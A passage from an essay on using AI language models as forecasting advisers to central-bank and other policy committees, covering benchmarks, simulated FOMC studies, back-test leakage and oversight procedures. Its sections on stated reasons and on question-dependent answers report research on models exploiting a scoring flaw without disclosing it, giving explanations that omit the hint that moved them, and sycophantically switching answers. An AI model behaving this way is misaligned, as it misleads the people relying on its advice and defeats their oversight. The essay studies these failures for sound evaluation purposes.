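The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests, scored 0.081. The best models' scores had been falling by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters' score in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If the trend held, the best models now forecast about as well as the best people on such questions.

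Tournament results support the same conclusion. In summer 2025, an AI system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 60 questions that was open to human forecasters.

A committee would be foolish to ignore such an impressive record, but it comes mostly from yes-or-no questions that were settled within weeks or months. The MPC wants forecasts of inflation two and three years ahead under different interest rates, and today's language models are too new to have been scored on those.

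### Imitating the FOMC

Other researchers have tried to reproduce a committee's decisions by simulating its members. Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, simulated 17 of the 19 people who take part in FOMC meetings. They extracted 24,333 statements of opinion from speeches, testimony, transcripts and press conferences. When they asked a simulated member a question, their program found a few relevant statements by the real member and gave them to a language model, along with a biography and the current figures for inflation, unemployment and the interest rate.

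They then converted each answer into numbers and placed it on a scale from dovish (favouring lower rates) to hawkish (favouring higher ones). They averaged the members' positions into an index, which a simple classifier used to forecast a rise, a hold or a cut.

*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) used seven simulated committee members with assigned beliefs, who could read one another's forecasts and revise their own for up to ten rounds. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) had a simulated economist propose three options to three simulated members, who discussed them and voted. The table shows how often each system got the direction of the decision right.

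| | Test | Correct | Correct using a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takano and colleagues | 60 turning points, 2000–25 | 31 | 30 (always predict a hold) |
| Helm and Dassori | 32 meetings, 2022–25 | 22 | 25 (repeat the last decision) |
| Hou and colleagues | 16 meetings, 2023–24 | 16 | 12 (repeat the last decision) |

Hou and colleagues also got the size of the change right at 15 of the 16 meetings. But they gave their agents the probabilities implied by financial markets two days before each meeting, when investors usually have a good idea of what the committee will decide. The fairest baseline would be the outcome with the highest market-implied probability, which can be found without a language model.

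Helm and Dassori's index never predicted a cut, although the committee made six. It did identify two of the seven meetings where the decision differed from the previous one, all of which a rule of repeating the last decision would necessarily miss. Asking the simulated members how they would vote gave the right decision at 17 meetings, barely better than the 15 from always predicting a hold. The index was better at tracking where rates were heading, matching the interest rate eight meetings later much more closely than the current rate, perhaps because members talk about higher rates well before they vote for them.

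By Takano and colleagues' own counts, debate increased their agents' bias towards predicting a hold, although their paper concludes the opposite. Across 420 individual forecasts, holds rose from 234 before the debate to 296 after it, and forecasts of a cut fell from 51 to 28. Twenty-four forecasts changed from a cut to a hold, and only one changed the other way. The group's accuracy still improved a little, but a committee that wanted a simulated debate to bring out minority views would have lost nearly half of the forecasts of a cut.

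All three studies used OpenAI models from 2024, and current models are far more capable. But a model that imitated a committee more closely would also repeat its mistakes. A perfect simulation of the FOMC on 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, would have voted unanimously to leave the rate at 2%.

### Why back-tests mislead

To back-test a forecasting model, researchers give it only the information available at some past date and compare its forecast with what happened. They can re-estimate a structural model or a random forest using only data available by that date. But a language model has usually been trained on newspapers, speeches and statistics from after that date, and researchers cannot easily remove what it learned from them.

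Suppose a model remembers the outcome of a share k of the questions, and gets a share a of the others right. Then

back-test score = k + (1 − k)·a

A model that has memorized none of the outcomes but forecasts with 80% accuracy would score 80% (k = 0, a = 0.8). So would a model that has memorized 60% of the outcomes and guesses the rest at random with even odds (k = 0.6, a = 0.5). On questions about future events, the first would still score 80%, but the second would score 50%.

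Two economists at the St. Louis Fed, Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici, had Google's PaLM model forecast American inflation as if from various dates between 2019 and 2023. They described the forecasts as in-sample. The model's errors were smaller than those of professional forecasters in most years, and its forecasts returned to 2% more slowly. The Bank of England's forecasts needed the same correction in 2022, but a model trained on text about the inflation would have made it without any insight into the economy.

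In 2025, Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu directly tested language models' memory of economic and financial series. They found that models could recall exact values from before their training data ended, but found no such recall for later values. Telling a model to ignore anything after a certain date did not stop it from using what it remembered. Hiding names and dates did not work either, because models could often infer them from the context.

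A language model's forecasts can benefit from hindsight even when it does not recall the exact outcome. Leland Crane, Akhil Karra and Paul Soto, also then at the Fed, found in 2025 that a model tended to blend the first published figure for a statistic with later revisions. On a typical past date, it was also likely to treat some unreleased data as available. If a language model were asked to advise the MPC's August 2008 meeting, its answer might partly reflect the later revision of second-quarter growth to a fall, and its advice would look better than the members' judgement for that reason.

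Helm and Dassori's index, which is based on simulated committees, did no better than always predicting a hold for meetings after its model's training data ended in late 2023. Information that was not yet public can also easily leak in through the documents researchers supply. When Helm and Dassori dated each Fed transcript to its meeting instead of its release about five years later, the index got 24 meetings right instead of 22.

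Hou and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leakage but argue that their agents reason from the data they receive. Their system got every meeting of 2018 right, but it may have relied on memory, because accounts of those meetings had been public for years before the model was trained. Takano and colleagues told their agents the month of each meeting, so memory could have helped there too, yet the agents got barely half right. A model may fail to recall an outcome it has read, so its score on past meetings, whether high or low, doesn't show how well it would forecast the next one.

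People have hindsight too, as Stevanović did when he chose the 1970s to correct his forecast and Bank of England staff did when they tested the rebuilt COMPASS. In both cases a reader can identify the later information and judge how much it helped. With a language model, even the developers may not be able to do this. Some researchers address the problem by training models only on text from before a given date, but these models are much smaller than the ones a committee would consult.

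### Stated reasons and actual causes

When a committee member asks why COMPASS forecasts lower inflation, staff can trace the forecast through the model's equations. A language model can also be asked to explain its forecast, but the explanation it gives may have little to do with how it produced the forecast.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In another test, they trained a model on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most versions of the test its reasoning mentioned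 this in less than 2% of cases.

For a committee, the hint could be a speech by the governor in the briefing papers. The adviser's forecast might move towards the governor's view while its explanation was only about wages.

In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a different sign of the problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger (or earlier, or longer) than another, then swapped the two things and asked again. Sometimes a model answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. This happened in about 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The size of the problem depends heavily on the model and also on the test, since the same Claude model did badly with hints.

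Human staff can also give reasons that weren't behind their decisions. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Goodfriend and King suspected something similar at the Riksbank, where the published inflation forecast may not have been the majority's reason for raising the rate.

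The experiments measured different things, so they don't show whether people or models are worse. But a committee can find out what moved a particular model forecast by removing an input, such as the governor's speech, and running the model again. It couldn't have tested Stockton's Greenbook forecasts this way, because he couldn't have forgotten a conversation and then made the forecast again.

### Answers that depend on the question

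A structural model returns the same number whoever runs it, but a language model's answer may depend on how a committee member phrases the question and what the member seems to believe. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user "sycophancy".

In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three leading language models questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to their answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the objection in 58% of cases. They went from wrong to right in 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in 15%. Changing an answer is often correct, but a committee member who sees the model do it can't tell whether the new answer is right.

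A prompt's wording can affect a model's answer even when it carries no opinion. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of a prompt, such as its spacing and punctuation, and found that one small model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. Larger, newer models are generally more consistent. Some variation remains even when the prompt stays the same. Hou and colleagues simulated each meeting five times, and in the basic version of their system about 13% of the agents' votes differed from that agent's most common vote.

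Takano and colleagues reminded their agents that a hold is "not necessarily always the best approach", but the agents still predicted too many holds. Any AI forecast involves small editorial choices like this reminder, and committee members would seldom see them.

Staff also adjust to their audience, since they know the governor's views and may want a promotion. People are sensitive to wording too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to an epidemic. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the safe option, compared with 22% when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

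Bank of England staff give all nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee the same forecast, so hawks and doves at least start from the same number. But if each member consults an AI adviser in private, a hawk may hear more about wages and a dove more about unemployment, and both may arrive at the meeting more confident than before. No experiment has yet tested this on a real rate-setting committee. It would be easy to test the adviser by asking it the same question with opposite opinions attached and comparing the forecasts. Testing staff this way would be harder, because the governor would have to mislead two groups who didn't know about each other.

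### Many committees, few models

Only a few companies make the most capable language models. If twenty central banks consult the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once.

Different models can also share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

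A formula shows what this costs anyone who hopes the mistakes will cancel out. If n advisers each have a typical error of s, and r is the correlation between any two advisers' errors, the typical error of their average is

s·√(r + (1 − r)/n)

If twenty advisers each have a typical error of 1 percentage point, their average forecast is typically off by 0.22 points when their errors are independent. It is off by 0.72 points when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and by 0.99 points when the correlation is 0.97.

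That last figure, which could hardly be much higher, is the correlation Bernanke found between the Bank of England's errors in forecasting inflation and those of private forecasters, all of whom were human.

But human forecasters' errors were so similar partly because nobody foresaw the price of gas. An unforeseeable shock produces correlated errors even among people who think differently. Kim and colleagues' test questions had answers that a model could in principle have known, so their result is better evidence that models reason alike or learned from the same text. Nobody has published the equivalent test for staff, which would remove the effects of energy prices and other common shocks from their forecasts, then compare those made before and after several banks adopted the same adviser.

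Helm and Dassori ranked the simulated FOMC members from dove to hawk using an OpenAI model, then again using one from the French company Mistral. The two rankings put about 85% of pairs of members in the same order. The agreement may be a good sign here, since both models used the same statements by the members. A committee comparing two AI advisers would also be unsure whether their agreement was a good sign.

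### An adviser that changes between meetings

The Bank of England announces when it rebuilds COMPASS, but a company that supplies a language model may update it every few months, sometimes without changing its name.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart in 2023. The March version correctly classified 84% of a set of numbers as prime or not prime, and the June version 51%. Critics replied that the model's behavior had changed more than its ability. Either kind of change would cause problems for a committee that had built its procedures around the March version.

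An update can also change how readily a model agrees with people. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, found that it had become too flattering, and withdrew the update within days. A committee that consulted ChatGPT that week could have received different advice than it would have a month earlier, even if the economy had not changed.

Committee members may not notice when a model is updated. A new head of forecasting may also see inflation differently from the last one, but members notice when a person leaves, and the replacement can read the old files. Hou and colleagues warn that a new version of the model they used could change their results. Takano and colleagues used a date-stamped version of their model, so others could repeat the test for as long as OpenAI keeps it available. Samruk-Kazyna runs SKAI on its own computers, so it could in principle keep an old version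 for as long as it likes.

Frequent updates also make scoring less useful. By the time anyone can score a three-year forecast, the model that made it will probably be obsolete, and its record may not apply to its successor.

### The case for an AI adviser

Defenders of AI advisers can answer that researchers know about all these faults because they could test for them. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model leaves out its real reason only because they could ask it thousands of questions and change one detail at a time. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the staff of the Fed or the Bank of England, who might leave out their real reasons more often.

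An adviser that members can question without limit would also have been useful in several of the meetings described earlier. Lacker, who got no number from the FOMC's staff in January 2008, could have asked a language model for the probability of a sudden switch into recession, then for the probability if house prices fell twice as far, then for the strongest case against its own answer. An MPC member could have asked for a fifteenth scenario without taking staff away from other work.

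Rerunning a model with some of its inputs withheld can also show what its answer depends on. When Takano and colleagues withheld the Beige Book, the Fed's summary of business conditions around the country, their system's F1 score (a measure of accuracy across the three possible decisions) fell from 0.48 to 0.39. Withholding recent interest-rate decisions reduced it only to 0.46. When Helm and Dassori withheld the current economic figures, their index stopped tracking the committee's decisions altogether. Committee members could use such a test to find which document the advice depended on, and then read that document themselves.

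The biggest advantage of AI advisers is that their judgement can be scored quickly. A committee member needs nearly forty years to accumulate 150 tests of their judgement. An AI adviser can answer 150 short-term questions in an afternoon, and many of the outcomes will be known within a few months, probably before the model's next update.

The argument is strongest for forecasts of the next few months, because a committee can test an adviser on many questions and soon learn the answers. It is weaker for the decisions committees got most badly wrong. Because runs on mortgage lenders are rare, a thousand questions about next month's unemployment would not have shown whether an adviser understood what such a run would do to the economy.

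Unlimited questioning also has a drawback. A member who dislikes a language model's first answer can keep objecting until the output matches their view, and Fanous's experiment suggests that this often won't take long. Human staff get tired of repeated questions, and their refusal to change the number is sometimes the most informative thing they can offer.

Ministers in Abu Dhabi and directors in Astana could run all of these tests on their own advisers now, but neither government has published a result.

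## Procedures for using a forecast that cannot be inspected

Commercial banks also use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate what a bond is worth and how much they could lose in a recession, and few bank directors could follow the mathematics. American bank supervisors have had a procedure for this since 2011, and a policy committee could adopt parts of it.

### Effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, usually called SR 11-7, on banks' models. They expected each bank to list its models, have each one tested before use by people who had not built it, and review each one at least once a year.

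The central idea in the current version of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is "effective challenge" by people who have the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. They examine the model's design, compare its output with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change.

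Supervisors wanted banks' models validated because banks have reasons to prefer models that predict small losses. With such a model, a bank may be able to hold less capital and its traders can take bigger positions. The guidance was never law, but examiners could criticise a bank that ignored it, and large banks built departments of validators.

Nobody has good evidence on how many errors those departments caught, because banks seldom publish them. In one well-known failure, validators at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model in January 2012 for estimating how much one of the bank's trading offices could lose, and the measured risk roughly halved. The bank's own investigators later found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. They also found some evidence that the validators had rushed under pressure. The office lost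 more than $6 billion that year. The validators had the expertise to catch the mistake but apparently lacked the standing within the bank to make the trading office wait.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April and is much less strict. Supervisors expect it to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC (2024), which insures bank deposits, had earlier set its threshold at $1 billion. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for not following the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

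The most useful part of the guidance for a committee with a commercial AI adviser is the section on models bought from outside. Even if a vendor withholds its code and data, the bank should find out how the vendor designed the model and what data went into it, then keep comparing its output with outcomes. But the agencies excluded generative AI from the guidance, so it doesn't cover language models.

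In November, following an executive order, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for what it calls "super intelligence". AI helped to draft the framework. Examiners can use it to classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much it does on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can move money may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

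These criteria don't give a clear answer for a committee's AI adviser. Its errors could have extremely large consequences, but it looks safe because it does nothing on its own and nine people vote after reading its output.

### Who validates the central bank?

The American guidance covers banking organisations, so the Fed's staff forecast falls outside it. The Fed has a team that validates the models in its bank stress tests, but those models produce capital requirements, which banks can object to. The Bank of England's rules on model risk, in force since 2024, likewise apply to the firms it supervises.

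Central banks have mostly relied on occasional outside reviews, such as those by Stockton and Bernanke, to check their economic forecasts. The Czech National Bank went further than most. According to its *External review of its monetary policy analytical and modelling framework*, it commissioned three outside evaluations of its modelling and decided in October 2024 to publish them in full, along with a survey of how other central banks use models.

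A visiting reviewer has expertise and independence but little power to get recommendations adopted. In 2012, Stockton told the Bank of England to separate the staff's forecast from the committee's, and the Bank declined. A permanent validator who could refuse to approve a forecast would be harder to ignore, but a governor would be much less willing to accept one.

A validator would most clearly have helped with the Riksbank's forecasts of foreign interest rates. The bank overestimated these rates year after year from 2009, and comparing forecasts with outcomes is a basic part of validation. A validator with enough authority could have made the board either change the assumption or defend it in writing. At the Fed in 2007, a validator would have reported that FRB/US had no banking sector, which everyone already knew. Rejecting a credit-crunch scenario based on the mild episode of the early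 1990s would have been more useful. The Bank of England's inflation forecast errors were small before 2021, so a validator would have had little to object to.

### Rules written after a railway contract

The British government wrote its own rules for models after an embarrassing failure in a rail competition. On 3 October 2012 the transport secretary cancelled the competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line because his department had found serious technical flaws in it, according to the Department for Transport's *The Laidlaw Inquiry*. The department had already chosen FirstGroup as the winner.

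Bidders had to arrange a loan facility to cover losses if the economy did worse than expected, and riskier bids needed larger facilities. The model officials used to calculate the amount mixed up inflation-adjusted and cash sums, according to Mondaq's *Intercity West Coast Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry*. A second analyst could have caught this kind of error, which can make a facility look adequate when it is far too small. At 3% inflation, £100 million in today's prices is £134 million in cash ten years later.

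But officials also overrode the model, setting the final amounts according to their own view of how much capital each bidder should contribute. They treated the bidders inconsistently and gave senior decision-makers and the minister inaccurate accounts of how they had reached the numbers. An error-free spreadsheet would not have prevented this. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) attributes the failure to unclear roles as well as inadequate quality assurance.

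HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), by Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, recommended giving each important model a single senior owner. It also recommended that officials presenting a model's results to ministers summarise who had checked the model and how, and say so if there had been no time to check it properly. More organisations should copy a practice the review found in one department, which held regular meetings where every modeller had to bring a mistake and explain it.

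Government analysts turned the recommendations into a handbook in 2015. The current edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). Its one rule without exceptions is that whoever does the analysis can't also formally assure it. Analysts should also keep a log of each assumption's effect and reliability, when and why somebody made it, and who signed it off. For black-box models, the effort shifts from reading the workings to testing the output. Subject experts examine the results, automatic checks look for odd behaviour, and the team reports regularly on the model's "health".

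The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) compared such expectations with what departments did.

| Expectation | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Somebody independent reviews the model | The reviewer usually sat in the same team as the analyst |
| Openness is the norm | The public could find nothing about 45 of 75 important models |
| Departments publish lists of their important models | 9 of 17 had done so since 2013, and only 4 had updated theirs since January 2017 |
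| Analysts measure uncertainty | Mostly single best estimates, with a few basic sensitivity tests |

The same auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models behind one department's accounts. Nobody independent had verified either model. The department corrected the figures before publication, so it lost no money. The case is still good evidence that independent checking works and that departments weren't using it nine years after Macpherson. The unit meant to raise standards had £1.3 million in 2020–21, and the Treasury never reviewed its bid for £4.9 million.

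People who check forecasts also miss errors. In 2023 the Department for Education discovered that it had mishandled forecasts of pupil numbers, causing an error of about £370 million in school funding that its staff did not catch in quality assurance. One promising way to train checkers is to give them a model with deliberate errors in it, as the energy department does. A committee could similarly ask staff to plant a known error in a practice forecast and see whether anybody finds it.

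The first edition of the handbook was five years old when SAGE considered Imperial's model in March 2020. Having someone other than the analyst check the work would not have corrected the doubling time, because the error came from old data. The 2025 edition suggests giving data a "sunset date", after which somebody must refresh or review them. In an epidemic that doubles every four days, the sunset date for a growth rate should be a few days away. With such a date on the first page, SAGE might have discovered before 13 March that its modellers' data were a week behind.

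### Writing down a number first

Committee members can protect some of their independence with little effort by recording their own forecasts before staff send theirs. Each member writes down a forecast for inflation one and two years ahead, a secretary keeps the numbers, and members may revise them after seeing the staff's. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, also starts with experts answering separately before they see each other's answers.

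Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, including having them give their own answer first. In 2021 they reported that these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's suggestions did, but that people disliked the versions that worked best.

In a less encouraging 2022 experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help and asked some of them to record a provisional answer first. Those radiologists were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Writing down an answer seems to make people stick to it, which helps if the answer is good.

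A committee could reduce this problem by having its staff combine the early numbers without asking anyone to defend them. The numbers would still not be fully independent, because every member has read last quarter's forecast.

The procedure would have been most revealing at the Riksbank, where Goodfriend and King doubted that the majority believed its own inflation forecast. If members of the majority had privately written down 1.4% and then endorsed a forecast close to 2%, there would be evidence to support that suspicion. The procedure would have added little at the Fed in 2007, because Rosengren, Yellen and Mishkin stated their doubts openly.

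### A second model from a separate team

The formula for averaging several advisers' forecasts implies that adding a second, equally accurate model reduces the typical error by 29% if the two models' errors are independent, by 13% if their correlation is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.97. A second model is therefore worth adding only if it goes wrong at different times from the main one. Kourentzes and Fildes argue for models from different traditions for this reason, and add that forecasters may notice gaps in their own thinking when two such models disagree.

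The best evidence for combining forecasts comes from epidemic forecasting. In 2022 Estee Cramer and colleagues scored 27 models of American Covid deaths over the first year and a half of the pandemic. Accuracy varied a lot between individual models and was more consistent for a forecast that combined all the eligible teams' predictions. These forecasts covered the next few weeks, though, so they are closer to the Bank of England's current-quarter estimates than to its forecast for year three.

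The Czech National Bank had been one of the few central banks to rely solely on a DSGE model, but its research department is now building an alternative. This could take two to three years, including testing, according to the bank's *External review of the CNB's monetary policy analytical and modelling framework*. Many smaller central banks lack the data and software for even one good model.

The earlier cases suggest that the second team has to choose its own inputs. Otherwise it will reproduce the main model's mistakes, as the British epidemic groups did when they agreed on a shared growth rate. A second Swedish team that took foreign interest rates from the futures market would have exposed the Riksbank's error at the next meeting.

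The committee also has to respond to the second model's forecast. In 2011 the FOMC had a memo containing the New York Fed's DSGE forecast of a slow recovery, but its median member still expected a fast one. A rule could require a written explanation whenever the two forecasts differ by more than, say, half a percentage point. Such a rule would have required somebody to read the memo, though the explanation might still have been wrong.

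### Dissenting from the forecast as well as the vote

A vote on the interest rate combines a member's view of the economy with their view of what to do about it. To separate the two, a committee can also ask each member whether they accept the forecast and, if not, what number they would put in its place. An answer such as "1.5% in two years, not 2%" can later be checked against the outcome, which is not possible with "risks to the downside".

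Members of the Riksbank's board could already dissent from the forecast in 2010, and Bank of England members can now explain their own views in the minutes. The majority does not have to respond in either case. Svensson and Ekholm repeatedly recorded their objection to the foreign rates, but the method hardly changed, so the main reason to record dissent is that other people can use it later.

Telling ministers that modellers disagreed might have mattered in March 2020, when SAGE gave them a single consensus view. Around 10 March Steven Riley, an epidemiologist at Imperial, gave his fellow modellers a paper arguing that mitigation would probably fail. Within a week SAGE favoured stronger measures. Deaths were doubling every few days, so even three days' warning that a serious modeller disagreed would have been valuable to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, though he might well have gone with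 the majority.

The main drawback is that members become less candid. FOMC members were less willing to voice disagreement once they knew outsiders would read the transcripts. A committee can record dissents immediately and publish them two years later, when the outcome is known and the member has less reason to worry about startling the markets, though ministers in an emergency would need to see the dissents at once.

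### A devil's advocate

Committees can also appoint someone to argue against the forecast, regardless of their own view. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy with consensus-seeking in groups working on a business case. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations and questioned their assumptions more, but consensus groups were happier with the decision and with one another.

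An appointed devil's advocate seems to be less effective than a real dissenter. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared the two, and the person who really held the minority view stimulated better thinking than any version of the devil's advocate role. One reason to expect this is that when someone objects at every meeting because it is their job, colleagues learn nothing from the fact that they objected and have only the argument to consider. When Rosengren objected, his colleagues also learned that a Reserve Bank president was worried.

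Using a language model as devil's advocate avoids putting a person's career at risk. Chiang and three co-authors had found in an earlier experiment that groups followed a faulty program more than individuals did. In 2024, they tested this approach by adding a language model to groups that were making decisions with an AI's recommendation. The model argued against the recommendation in some groups and against the majority's view in others. It replied to members in only some of the groups.

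The versions that argued against the AI's recommendation showed some promise in getting groups to rely on it when appropriate and ignore it otherwise. Groups did not find the task much more work, and they preferred the versions that replied. This is suggestive evidence from one experiment. It favours having a committee direct objections at the staff forecast, rather than at the majority's view, before members have made up their minds.

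In 2025, Soohwan Lee and colleagues studied the effect of rank by having a language model raise counterarguments in twelve groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. Participants were more satisfied with the discussion and the result, especially the person in the minority. This is encouraging for a new committee member who disagrees with the governor, but greater satisfaction doesn't imply greater accuracy. In the 1986 study, the more satisfied groups made worse recommendations.

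An AI devil's advocate may drop its objections as soon as a member disputes them, so the committee should get them in writing before discussion starts. If the same model drafted the forecast, it may miss the same things in both roles.

Of the named cases, a devil's advocate could have helped most at SAGE's meeting of 13 March 2020, because challenging the unanimous argument about a second peak required no data. In August 2008 the MPC had a member who sincerely disagreed, Blanchflower, which was better than having a devil's advocate, but the other members outvoted him.

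### Scoring every override

A log of overrides contains the staff's forecast, the committee's forecast, the reason for the change and who wanted it. Once the outcome is known, someone adds whether the change made the forecast more accurate. The AQuA Book's assumptions log has most of these columns, but not the one for accuracy. American supervisors suggest a similar check in their guidance, in which banks compare judgement-based models with outcomes to see how good the judgement was. Bank of England staff published their statistical tests as a free Python package with *Learning from forecast errors*.

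Suppose a committee makes eight decisions a year, overrides the forecast every time, and learns each outcome after two years. If 60% of its overrides are improvements, how long would it take the committee to tell from its log that it is doing better than a coin toss?

The natural test is a one-sided binomial test. It sets a pass mark for the number of successful overrides, high enough that a coin-tosser would reach it no more than 5% of the time. To be useful, the log should also be long enough that a committee with a true 60% success rate passes at least 80% of the time. The standard approximation for the number of overrides needed is

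n ≈ ((1.645·√(0.5·0.5) + 0.84·√(0.6·0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 152

The exact test needs slightly more overrides, 158, of which at least 90 have to succeed. At eight overrides a year, that takes nearly 20 years, plus two more until the last outcome is known. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates and for a committee that overrides the forecast at only one meeting in four.

| True success rate | Overrides needed | Years, overriding every time | Years, overriding one time in four |
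|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 620 | 80 | 312 |
| 60% | 158 | 22 | 81 |
| 70% | 37 | 7 | 21 |
| 80% | 18 | 4 | 11 |

A log that the MPC opened in January 2027 would not yield a result until around the start of 2049. An individual member would be unlikely to pass the equivalent test in a three-year term. Even a member with a true 60% success rate who overrode the forecast at all 24 meetings would pass only about one time in five.

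Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the results of different overrides are independent. With a two-year wait, sixteen overrides are always awaiting their outcomes, and one jump in gas prices can make all of them look right or wrong together. If the results within each two-year batch had a correlation of 0.2, the committee would need 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4 times as many overrides, and 22 years would become 81.

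Recording the size of each improvement can reduce the number of overrides needed for a test. If the sizes follow a bell curve, testing the average gain takes about 100 overrides, or 14 to 15 years, instead of 158. But economic shocks don't follow a bell curve, and one enormous gain in 2020 could dominate the average.

A log is much better at detecting consistent bias than at measuring skill. If a forecast is unbiased, the chance that five separate misses are all too high is 1 in 32. Five two-year periods take a decade, but that would have been soon enough to expose the Bank of England's persistent overprediction of unemployment. The Bank noticed the error in 2015 but kept making it, so someone with the power to change the forecast also has to read the log.

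### Bodies that decide rarely

Interest-rate committees make decisions more often than most. A pandemic committee may decide whether to close schools only once in a generation, so that decision cannot be scored from a log. The committee can still score the forecasts around it. SAGE's modellers projected hospital admissions weekly, and each projection could be compared with the outcome within a month, so the committee could have quickly spotted a group whose projections were consistently too low. But skill at forecasting next month's admissions may be little evidence of skill at predicting how people will behave in a lockdown.

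Central banks could also get more cases by pooling their records. Twenty banks with eight decisions each could collect 158 overrides in a year if they all kept comparable logs. These overrides would be far from independent, since shocks like the inflation of 2021–22 hit nearly all the banks at once, but over several years the banks could still compare types of override. They might find that overrides usually help when they raise a wage forecast, but usually don't when they adjust the inflation forecast for year three.

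When a decision has no precedent, the committee has to check the forecast before the outcome is known. It can have someone outside the team verify the model, put dates on the assumptions, and ask what would have to be true for the other option to be better. Most of this requires staff and preparation to be in place before the emergency.
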